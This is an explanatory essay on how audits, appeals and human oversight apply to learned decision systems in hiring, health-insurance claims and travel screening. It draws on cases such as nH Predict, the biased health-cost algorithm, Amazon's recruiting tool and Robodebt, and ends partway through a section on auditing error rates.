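# Audit, contestation and human oversight of consequential decisions made by learned systems

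## Which decisions are these, and where does a learned system enter them?

Employers, insurers and border authorities make decisions about very large numbers of people, and a single decision can leave someone without a job interview, payment for medical care or permission to travel. Many of these organisations now use learned systems to help make these decisions. A learned system is a program whose decision behaviour comes from being fitted to data in training, rather than from rules written by people, as in conventional software. Its trained component, the model, turns facts about a case into a score, a category or a piece of text, and a person or other software then acts on that output.

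Three safeguards are meant to keep such systems in check. An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, to determine whether it works acceptably across its cases. In contestation, the affected person challenges a decision and someone has a duty to reconsider it, to determine whether the organisation treated that person rightly. Human oversight means that people monitor the system or review its outputs and have the power to intervene. Success with one safeguard doesn't ensure success with the others. A system that gets 95 cases in 100 right may pass its audit and still have wronged the claimant who appeals, and a fair hearing for that claimant doesn't correct the other four errors.

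Estimates of how common these systems are vary with who runs the survey and which uses it counts. SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% of organisations used AI in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. (It gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.) Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in human resources, so the share of applicants who encounter such a system is probably higher than the share of employers who use one. Polls by companies that sell to job-seekers tend to give higher figures. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI During the Recruitment Process* reports that 79% of the 1,000 hiring managers polled by Resume Genius said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring. Only 35% used it to screen or rank applications, which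 is the relevant use here.

NAIC (2025), the association of US state insurance commissioners, surveyed 93 health insurers between November 2024 and January 2025 and found that 84% were using AI or machine learning. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) puts the share using it for prior authorisation, the insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it, at 37%. Humphreys (2025) explains in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that the NAIC survey deliberately included generalised linear models, a type of statistical formula that insurers used long before anyone called it AI. Those formulas are learned systems too, since their behaviour comes from data.

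### Training, scores and errors

Suppose an employer wants a model to help sort job applications. The employer collects the records of past applicants and labels each with an outcome, such as whether the company hired them. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as the procedure allows. The model can then score a new applicant, say from 0 to 100.

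A score does nothing until someone attaches a consequence to it. The usual way is a threshold, the score at which the organisation starts to treat a case differently. Imagine that 100 people apply, that 20 of them would do the job well, and that the employer tries two thresholds:

| Threshold | Applicants who advance | Selection rate | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 25 | 25% | 10 | 5 |
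| 60 | 40 | 40% | 22 | 2 |

The selection rate is the share of applicants who advance. A false positive is a case the system wrongly flags, here an applicant who advances but would do the job badly. A false negative is a case it wrongly misses, here a good applicant the employer rejects. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 60 lets three more good applicants advance but adds twelve wasted interviews. Training cannot determine whether the change is worthwhile, because it depends on how much each kind of error matters and to whom.

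Which of the two errors hurts the person also depends on the setting. In hiring, where a flag favours the applicant, the harmful error is a false negative. When an insurer's system flags a claim for denial, or a border system flags a traveller as a risk, the harmful error is a false positive. A supplier's promise of "few false positives" therefore addresses the error that hurts a traveller, but not the one that hurts a job applicant.

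The example specifies how many applicants would have done well. A real employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed, so most of its false negatives stay invisible. The label "hired" also records only what earlier recruiters chose, so a model trained on it predicts recruiters' choices, which may or may not track good work. Insurers face the same difficulty. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* describes tools that learn from historical claims outcomes and predict coverage decisions from past patterns. Mello and colleagues warn that training on past decisions can entrench an insurer's wrongful denials, because training treats each old denial as the correct answer.

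### A job application

An applicant fills in a form and uploads a CV. The employer's recruiting software, often from an outside supplier such as Workday, breaks the text into fields such as jobs held, dates and qualifications. A model compares these with the vacancy and produces a score or a place in a ranking. The employer may set a cut-off score, accept the supplier's preset one, or set none and let the recruiter read down the list. The recruiter then opens some of the applications, and a hiring manager later chooses among the interviewed candidates. The applicant receives an interview invitation, a rejection or nothing, and the employer normally doesn't share the score or rank.

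It is hard to establish how often the software rejects people with no recruiter involved. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports a poll in which 65% of hiring managers said that AI rejects applicants before a person reviews them. That seems high given SHRM's finding that only 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting, mostly for routine tasks such as extracting text from CVs and scheduling interviews. SHRM's survey is better documented, so the 65% figure is best read as a sign that the practice exists, not as a measure of how common it is.

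### A claim for continued nursing care

The insurance case comes from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US public health programme for people aged 65 and over. After a hospital stay, an older patient may move to a skilled nursing facility for short-term care and rehabilitation. The insurer pays for as long as the care is medically necessary, so someone has to judge when it no longer is.

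A model can enter here by predicting the length of the stay. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019. A contractor, naviHealth, managed such care for insurers with an algorithm named nH Predict. A naviHealth document appears to project that the patient would need 16.6 days, based on the experience of "similar patients". According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the prediction drove the denial in this one case.

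In a case like this, nobody has to choose a cut-off score, because the predicted length of stay can serve as the limit. If 16.6 days is something like an average, many similar patients went home sooner and many needed longer. A rule that stopped payment at the average would fail many of the patients who needed longer, even if the model were highly accurate.

UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three insurers under investigation, told the Subcommittee that only physician reviewers can issue a final denial for lack of medical necessity. UnitedHealthcare, whose parent company bought naviHealth in 2020, added that the algorithm did not decide on admissions to nursing facilities.

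The patient sees a denial and a notice of the right to appeal. The first appeal goes to the insurer and the second to an independent reviewer under contract to the government, with three more levels after that. The patient may never learn that a prediction existed. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell healthcare providers when they have used AI, and that only half have any process for deciding when to tell patients.

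### A traveller's form

Several governments now require visa-exempt visitors to apply for permission before they travel. The United States has ESTA, the United Kingdom has the ETA, and the European Union has built ETIAS but not yet launched it. Euronews reported an indefinite delay in August (*Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again*, 2026), and Rowland (*ETIAS*, 2026) found in October that the system still had no launch date and was unlikely to start before the end of the year.

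The European design is nonetheless public enough to follow. The traveller completes an online form. According to eu-LISA, the EU agency for large border databases, software then checks each form against EU and Interpol databases, a dedicated watch-list and a set of screening rules. A form that matches nothing goes through without anyone reading it. If there is a match, officials process the form by hand, first in a central unit and then in the country concerned. Frontex, the EU border agency, hosts the central unit, which also draws up the risk indicators and screening rules. The public authority therefore sets its own threshold, whereas an employer may use one set by its supplier.

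Much of what ETIAS does, such as looking up a passport number in a database, is conventional software and involves no training. Any learned element is in the screening rules, for which officials can draw on statistics about earlier applications and refusals. People still write those rules, so ETIAS is a borderline case of a learned system.

The traveller sees a permission or a refusal, and may learn of the refusal far from any border. *Algorithmic Truth-Making* (Eskiduman, 2026) describes how airlines and ferry companies check for the permission before boarding. A person whom the system has wrongly matched may be refused boarding by a check-in clerk or face repeated extra questioning, often with no clear explanation of which piece of data caused the problem.

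### Deciding, recommending and ordering

The software in these cases has different amounts of power over the outcome. Some systems make the decision themselves, and no person intervenes. For example, a traveller whose form produces no matches gets permission automatically. Other systems make a recommendation, and a person then decides the case. Insurers say their denials work this way. A system may also only set the order in which people read the cases.

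The same system can decide some cases and leave others to people. In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a model that sorted requests for care into those the company could approve automatically and those it would set aside for staff. Staff would make every refusal. Insurers normally seem to use AI more for approvals than for denials. In Humphreys's survey, 52 insurers reported using AI in approving prior authorisation for individual health plans, and nine reported using it in denials.

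US state laws build on the same distinction but draw the line in different places. Nebraska forbids insurers to deny care as medically unnecessary solely on the basis of AI output, so a system may still recommend a denial. Texas forbids any use of AI for such denials and limits it to administrative support and fraud detection, according to KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

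A recommendation can still settle a case in practice. When UnitedHealthcare tested its sorting model, which could not itself deny requests, staff handled cases faster and denied more of them. The company said reviewers were finding contrary evidence that earlier reviews had missed. That may be true, but an outsider cannot tell from the Subcommittee's documents whether staff were reviewing cases better or deferring more to the model.

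European law partly addresses the problem. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes how regulators and judges have kept that phrase from becoming a loophole. Guidelines from 2017 require human involvement to be more than "a token review". In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

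Ordering is the mildest of these roles when the list is short enough to read in full, but with a longer list it can work as a cutoff. Suppose the employer with 100 applicants sets no threshold. The software ranks everyone, and a recruiter has time in one afternoon to read the top 25. The result is the same as with a threshold at 70, because the same 25 people advance to a human reader and the same five good applicants go unread. If 200 similar people apply for the next vacancy and the recruiter has the same amount of time, the effective selection rate drops from 25% to 12.5%, although nobody chose a stricter standard. Such an increase is realistic. HR Dive reported LinkedIn figures showing that the number of US applicants per open role has doubled since spring 2022.

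All three safeguards are difficult to apply to the applicant in 60th place. Auditors can identify her if the employer keeps the rankings and a record of which applications the recruiter opened. Contestation is harder, because no one made a decision about her that she could challenge, and she has probably heard nothing. Human oversight did not extend to her application, because the recruiter reviewed only 25 files and hers was not one of them.

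## How does a learned system differ from conventional software?

An applicant who wanted to know why recruiting software ranked her 60th might ask to see its code. If the software were conventional, the code would contain a line such as "if the applicant has no degree, subtract 20 points", and a programmer could find it and work out who wrote it and when. The code of a learned system has no such line, only instructions for training a model and applying it. The same instructions can produce opposite rules, depending on the records the model is trained on.

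### One program, two rules

A very simple training program might use two yes-or-no questions about job applicants: whether they have a degree and whether they have at least three years' experience. For each question, it goes through a firm's past applicants, predicts "hired" for every yes and "rejected" for every no, and counts how many predictions are correct. It keeps the question with the most correct predictions and uses it to sort new applicants.

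Firms A and B both run this program. To make the comparison easy, suppose the same six people once applied to both.

| Past applicant | Degree | Three years' experience | Outcome at firm A | Outcome at firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Hired | Hired |
| 2 | Yes | No | Hired | Rejected |
| 3 | Yes | No | Hired | Rejected |
| 4 | No | Yes | Rejected | Hired |
| 5 | No | Yes | Rejected | Hired |
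| 6 | No | No | Rejected | Rejected |

At firm A, the degree question matches all six outcomes and the experience question matches only two, so the program keeps the degree question. At firm B, the counts are reversed, so it keeps the experience question. A seventh person, with ten years' experience and no degree, then applies to both firms. Firm A's model rejects her and firm B's model advances her, even though the two firms' source code is identical.

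The rule is easy to find in this example because each model consists of a single question. Commercial models can contain anything from a handful of numbers to many billions, and in the larger ones each number shifts the score only slightly. Someone with a large model's code and numbers can compute any applicant's score but still has no rule short enough to read, so people mostly study large models by submitting cases and looking at the results. A small model, such as an insurer's generalised linear model with ten inputs, can fit on one page, and an actuary can see how much each input counts. Even a learned system this readable gets its rule from the data.

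### A label that measures the wrong thing

Training fits a model to its label, which is often whatever the organisation already had on file. The best-documented case of this going wrong comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that health systems used to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later health records, which outsiders almost never get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

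The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated removing this gap by swapping healthier White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

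The cause was the label, because the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, while the programme was meant for people with complex health needs. Cost generally rises with need, since sicker people receive more care, but care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attribute the gap to barriers such as poverty and transport, and to how the health system treats Black patients and how much they trust it. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates Black patients' needs.

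The model predicted spending accurately. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who compared the scores with the label would have found almost nothing wrong. The problem was validity, the degree to which a score measures what the decision is supposed to depend on. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that even a conventional validity test would have cleared the model. That is plausible for a test of how well the score predicts spending, but it seems too strong for a test of whether spending measures need, because Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing scores with actual illness.

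They also tried changing the label. They trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, each to predict a different outcome:

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This experiment used existing data, so it shows that the fault could be fixed but doesn't show whether patients in the programme benefited.

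Doctors could have corrected the error, because the hospital asked them to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th percentile, but they corrected very little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. A simulated lottery among patients with similar scores gave 18.3%, and choosing the sickest patients at each score level would have given 26.9%.

### Copying past decisions

In hiring, the most convenient training label is recruiters' past decisions. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the usual example of what can result. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, describes the tool's development. From 2014, a team at Amazon built models that rated applicants from one to five stars, using patterns in CVs the company had received over ten years. Most of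 those CVs came from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges.

Amazon's models could learn to mark down CVs that mentioned a women's chess club without anyone writing a rule to do so. Dastin doesn't specify which outcome the models predicted, but they probably learned this from past hiring records. If few of the people hired had "women's" on their CVs, the word would be associated with rejection in those records, and a model fitted to them would count it against later applicants. This would happen whether the earlier recruiters were prejudiced or merely had few women to choose from for some roles.

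The project failed partly because of bias, but also because the tool often recommended unqualified people. The sources described its results as almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. According to the sources, recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. No outsider examined the models. The case is good evidence that this kind of failure occurs in a well-resourced company, but it gives little basis for judging how large the effect was or whether any applicant lost a job because of it.

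### Deleting the protected trait

Amazon edited its models to make them neutral to the offending terms, but the people on the project knew this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't find other ways to sort candidates with the same effect. Their concern was reasonable, because the models recognised some 50,000 terms and favoured CVs containing verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appear more often on male engineers' CVs.

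A model can disadvantage women even after sex is removed from its training data. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply to a firm, which hires 30 of the men and 10 of the women. Thirty of the women and five of the men have a gap in their careers. The recruiters ignore gaps, so within each sex, people with and without gaps are hired at the same rate. We can then expect the firm to have hired 9 of the 35 people with a gap (26%) and 31 of the 65 without one (48%). If the firm deletes the sex column and trains a model on these decisions, the model will learn to give lower scores to people with career gaps, although the recruiters never did. This will disadvantage most of the women, as well as the five men with gaps.

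The health-cost algorithm is a real case of the same problem, since its developer had deliberately excluded race from the inputs. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain in a 2020 article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that most of the data left after such a deletion carry traces of the same bias. For example, a person's number of previous offences partly reflects how heavily the police watched their neighbourhood. Developers must then choose between throwing out nearly all the data and keeping biased data.

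Deleting an attribute such as race or sex from the data can also make bias harder to detect. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and White patients only because the hospital's records included race. An employer that never records applicants' sex can truthfully report that its model doesn't use that information, but the employer can't easily check whether the model rejects women at a higher rate than men.

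### New cases and new training

Much like conventional software, a trained model that nobody retrains keeps treating cases the same way. But the cases may change, and a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it now receives is called distribution shift. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink was an excellent sign of cancer in the training pictures. The ink is no use in a clinic where the model is supposed to see lesions before a doctor marks them. Similarly, a hiring model trained before applicants had chatbots may treat fluent prose as a sign of a careful candidate, and continue to do so after chatbots make everyone's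 writing fluent.

The usual remedy is to retrain on recent cases, which changes the rule. Suppose applicants are scarce the next year, and firm A's recruiters override the model's rejections and hire five people with experience but no degree. The firm then retrains on all eleven records. The degree question now matches six outcomes and the experience question matches seven, so the program chooses the experience question. Firm A would now advance the woman with ten years' experience whom it rejected in the spring, but a log of code changes would not show the new rule because the code has not changed.

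If she challenges the spring decision, the firm can reconstruct it only if it kept the old model. Auditors have a related problem, because their findings apply only to the version they tested. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, argue that firms retrain their matching systems too often for auditors to keep up with hand-made test CVs. They are promoting an automated alternative, which gives them a reason to stress the difficulty, but an annual audit of a model that changes every month does leave most versions untested. For the screening of air passengers, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention.

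### Equally accurate models that disagree

Firm C also uses the training program. It hired applicants 1, 2 and 4 from the table and rejected the other three, so each question matches four of the six outcomes. The program has to keep one question. If it keeps the one whose column comes first in the spreadsheet, the order of the columns determines whether the woman with ten years' experience and no degree gets an interview.

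Large models involve many arbitrary choices like this, such as the random numbers from which training starts. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out cases, which are set aside for testing. Let R(f) be the average error of model f on cases like those in its training data, and let R* be the lowest average error the procedure can reach. The Rashomon set, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, contains every model with R(f) ≤ R* + ε, where ε is a small margin. Testing on held-out cases cannot show which of these models to use, although they may behave very differently on other kinds of case.

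D'Amour and colleagues took five copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random starting numbers. They then trained each copy 20 separate times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, again varying only the random numbers. The 100 resulting models all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their results varied far more on stress tests, which probe for particular weaknesses such as relying on words the two sentences share, and a model's standard score was usually a poor guide to its stress-test results.

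Another of their experiments used models that rate how similar two sentences are. Some treated "man" as clashing with "receptionist" or "nurse", and "woman" as clashing with "mechanic" or "doctor", while others from the same training procedure did not. Accuracy was only weakly related to this stereotyping, so choosing a model with less of it may not require giving up much accuracy, but an employer that compares suppliers on accuracy alone could easily choose a model with more.

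BERT is now an old and very small model, and these experiments measured its behaviour on test sentences, not decisions about people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) comes closer to real decisions because it uses a well-known US dataset on criminal reoffending. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one made different predictions from it for over 17% of people. Across the competing models, the prediction for 44% of people depended on which model was used.

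Later work suggests that such figures can overstate the problem. The 44% includes everyone for whom even one competing model gives a different prediction, however many others agree. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the amount of overlap between models' predictions matters more than the number of models, and that the disagreement may be far less severe than a worst-case analysis implies. For clinical models, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds that raising accuracy helps reduce arbitrary predictions, though relying on a single model still exposes some patients to them. For deep learning, however, *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites evidence that adding further requirements when choosing a model doesn't remove the disagreement. The rate in hiring or insurance could be higher or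 lower than in criminal justice, and an organisation can find out only by training several models and comparing them.

Even a low rate can matter to an individual, though. If an equally accurate model would have advanced a rejected applicant, the employer can't justify the rejection by pointing to the model's accuracy. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses this "crisis of justifiability" and notes that it makes decisions harder to contest. Two recruiters may also disagree about a CV, but an applicant rejected by one may do better with the next, while a single model used by many employers repeats the same arbitrary choice at all of them.

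Model multiplicity, the existence of several equally accurate models, also gives developers some freedom. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask how developers can use this freedom and still justify their choice. If two models are equally accurate and one rejects far fewer women, an employer has little excuse for using the other. Black, Koepke and colleagues, in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, want a duty to search for the less discriminatory model in employment, housing and credit. The search would not help a qualified person whom every accurate model ranks low, which could happen if all the models were trained on the same flawed label.

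### Robodebt, a written rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme went badly wrong without any learned component. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to look for people it had overpaid in social security. The software took a person's income for a period from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The government demanded repayment from people who couldn't explain a discrepancy.

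Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software would have spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights and treated her as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight in which she claimed. Peter Whiteford, a social security expert quoted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, explains that the scheme assumed stable earnings throughout the year, which many people on benefits don't have. Officials had used averaging before, but LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* notes that they did so seldom, usually with the person's agreement and alongside other evidence.

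A lawyer could state the fault in one sentence: the law required the debt to be based on what someone earned each fortnight, and an annual figure doesn't establish that. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case for Deanna Amato, whose debt was based on income averaging. The government conceded before the hearing. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*, the court order stated that the decision-maker "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in that amount. The court made the orders by consent, without a full trial, but the reasoning applied to everyone whose debt had the same basis.

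The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In June 2026 the court approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, in addition to A$112 million from 2021.

If the government had instead trained a model on past overpayment cases, and the model had learned to flag people with irregular earnings, it might have targeted many of the same people. But Amato's lawyers would have had no formula to put before a judge. They would have needed the results of thousands of other cases to show a pattern, and the government could have replied that it had since retrained the model.

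### A general model with a prompt

An employer can also skip training and give an applicant's CV to a general language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, with a prompt such as "Score this CV from 0 to 100 for fit with the job description". Anyone can read the prompt, as they could a written rule, but it doesn't define "fit". How the model scores fit depends on the supplier's training, which used huge amounts of text that the employer has never seen, most of it unrelated to hiring.

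The model hasn't been fitted to the employer's own past decisions, so it can't copy them unless the employer puts examples in the prompt. But it does bring associations from its general training. When D'Amour and colleagues ran a test of social stereotypes on their five copies of BERT, the scores differed by 3.35 points. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, which differed in size, design and training data. Today's models are far larger and receive further training meant to curb such behaviour, so that figure is out of date. An employer still takes on whatever associations remain, though, and these can change with the model. Audits found that the direction of name bias reversed between model generations.

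A recruiter can change the prompt in seconds, often without anyone recording it, and the supplier can update the model without the employer doing anything. The same CV may receive different scores on two runs, because these models usually generate text partly at random. Instructing the model to ignore gender doesn't remove the applicant's first name, which often indicates gender, from the CV. If the employer asks the model to explain a score, the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced the score.

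### How far does the contrast hold?

Robodebt's rule was simple, but for more than four years its simplicity didn't help the people subject to it. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging, and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The government then continued the scheme despite numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. Written rules are easy to examine only for people who have access to them, so the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that government make its business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny.

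Learned systems contain more explicit human decisions than the contrast with conventional software suggests. People choose the label, the training records and the threshold. The fault in the health-cost algorithm came from one of these choices and is as easy to state as Robodebt's. The developer used cost as a proxy for need. Finding this fault took unusual access and a statistical study, but nobody had to interpret the numbers inside the model.

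The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues go further, arguing in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than human judgement does. A recruiter who prefers men may not admit it or even know it, and nobody can rerun her decision with a different name on the same CV. An investigator can run that test on a model thousands of times, and can also examine the label and the training data. The health-cost study, which Kleinberg's co-author Sendhil Mullainathan also worked on, is probably the best illustration of the argument. Amazon's case also supports it, since the company noticed its tool's bias about a year after the work began.

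As Kleinberg and colleagues say themselves, the argument holds only if the law requires organisations to keep the relevant records and let investigators see them. Without that requirement, a model can be harder to challenge than a person. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Dastin that suing an employer over automated hiring could be exceedingly difficult, because applicants might never know that the employer had used it. Kleinberg and colleagues also compare models with human judgement rather than with written rules. A published rule is easier to check than either a recruiter or a model, although nobody may be able to write a good one for a task like judging CVs.

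The table sets out the practical differences, on the assumption that the person checking has full access in each case.

| | Conventional software | Model trained on an organisation's records | General language model with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rule lies | In code that people wrote | In numbers fitted to past cases, together with people's choice of label and threshold | In the supplier's trained numbers, steered by the prompt |
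| What changes it | An edit to the code | Retraining or a new threshold; a shift in the cases can also change the error rate while the rule stays the same | An edit to the prompt or an update by the supplier |
| What a passed test proves | The rule works on the tested cases, and a reader of the code can often work out what it does with others | This version does well on average on similar cases, judged against its label | This version with this prompt did well on the tested cases, though another run may differ |
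| What a correction involves | Rewriting the faulty rule and reworking the cases it affected | Changing the label or the data, retraining, and testing again for new errors | Rewording the prompt or changing the model, then testing again |

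## What can an audit measure, and what access does it need?

Nobody can determine a large model's decision rule by reading its parameters, so an auditor has to infer how the system behaves from other evidence, such as whom it selected, how it scores invented cases and which records it learned from. These methods measure different things. A hiring model can give men and women with identical CVs the same score and still advance far fewer women, and an auditor would have to both test matched CVs and compare selection rates to discover this.

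### Selection rates

The least demanding method needs only the outcomes and each person's group. Suppose 400 men and 100 women apply to an employer, and its software advances 200 of the men and 35 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 35%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for women it is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

The usual US benchmark is the four-fifths guideline, part of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not its designer intended it to.

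Luck can also produce a gap, so auditors usually add a significance test. If sex made no difference, the best estimate of everyone's chance of advancing would be 235 in 500, or 47%. The test divides the observed gap by the amount that luck would typically move it:

z = (0.50 − 0.35) / √(0.47 × 0.53 × (1/400 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.7

By convention, a z above 1.96 is significant, because luck alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. Now suppose an employer has a fifth of the applicants and the same rates, so that 40 of 80 men and 7 of 20 women advance. The ratio is still 0.70, but z drops to about 1.2. This doesn't show that the software treats men and women equally, because the employer has too few applicants to tell. If two more women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

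A very large employer has the opposite problem. With 40,000 men and 10,000 women, rates of 50% and 48% give a comfortable ratio of 0.96 but a z of about 3.6. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small or a recruiting drive has made the applicant pool unusual.

The guideline's legal standing is weak. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulation. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, plans to rescind them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*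 reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected a final rule in November that would take effect in January 2027, but none had appeared. Auditors will still need the ratio, if only because New York City's law on hiring software requires it.

The ratio works badly when the harmful outcome is rare. If border software stops 2% of one group of travellers and 4% of another, the second group is twice as likely to be stopped. But an auditor who divided the second group's pass rate, 96%, by the first group's, 98%, would get 0.98 and see nothing wrong. For insurance denials and border checks, it makes more sense to compare the rates of the harmful outcome.

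The ratio also doesn't show why the rates differ. The women in the example may have had less of the experience the job requires, or the model may give lower scores to applicants with career gaps. Raghavan and Kim (2026) explain that in US courts, such statistics help establish an initial case that a practice deserves further scrutiny. They contrast this with developers' use of the same statistics as a target when building a model. The employer above could reach 0.80 by advancing any five more women, even the five weakest candidates, without addressing the cause of the gap.

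### Paired tests

A paired test isolates one possible cause of a decision. The auditor submits two applications that differ in only one trait, usually the name, and compares the decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with fourteen language models. They built 24,024 pairs of profiles, each pair with one distinctively White name and one distinctively Black name, and asked every model whether to advance each person to a phone interview.

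OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave both profiles the same answer in 22,628 of the pairs. In 953 pairs it advanced only the White-named profile, and in 443 only the Black-named one. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired data, uses just these 1,396 disagreements. A pair in which both profiles advance, or both fail, gives no sign that the name mattered in either direction. If names made no difference overall, the disagreements should split about evenly, as coin tosses would. With b and c for the two counts:

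χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The matching pairs do affect the size of the gap, since 510 out of 24,024 is only 2.1 percentage points.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but these were not quite independent because each job advert was shared by four pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore resampled whole adverts and recalculated, which changed none of their main conclusions. They also tightened the significance level from 0.05 to 0.0036 to allow for testing fourteen models at once, and the race gaps for two models were no longer significant.

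A significant paired test is strong evidence that the changed detail caused the difference, but it covers only the details the auditor thought to change. The firm that deleted the sex column, for example, ended up with a model that marks down career gaps. Swapping "John" for "Joan" on a CV would not change the model's output, because the model never uses the name. The impact ratio among real applicants would show the disadvantage to women.

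Auditors now often use a language model to write the test CVs, and the model may change the apparent qualifications along with the name. Yashwant and colleagues reduce this risk by generating a neutral CV first and adding the trait being tested in a separate step. They also show that auditors of ranking software have to choose what counts as a different outcome. A name might lower a score slightly, move someone ten places, or push them below the point where the recruiter stops reading. In their demonstration, changes in scores and shortlists stayed within tolerance, but the average change in rank produced borderline results. One of these came from the neutral CVs, so the borderline results are probably partly noise.

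An outsider can run paired tests on an employer by sending it invented CVs. Inventing insurance claims or travel applications would probably be fraud, so paired tests in those fields usually need the cooperation of whoever runs the system.

### Error rates, and the choice between them

Neither method checks whether the decisions were right. To check this, the auditor needs the true outcome of each case. The auditor can then compare how often the system errs in each group, but several reasonable ways of making this comparison conflict.

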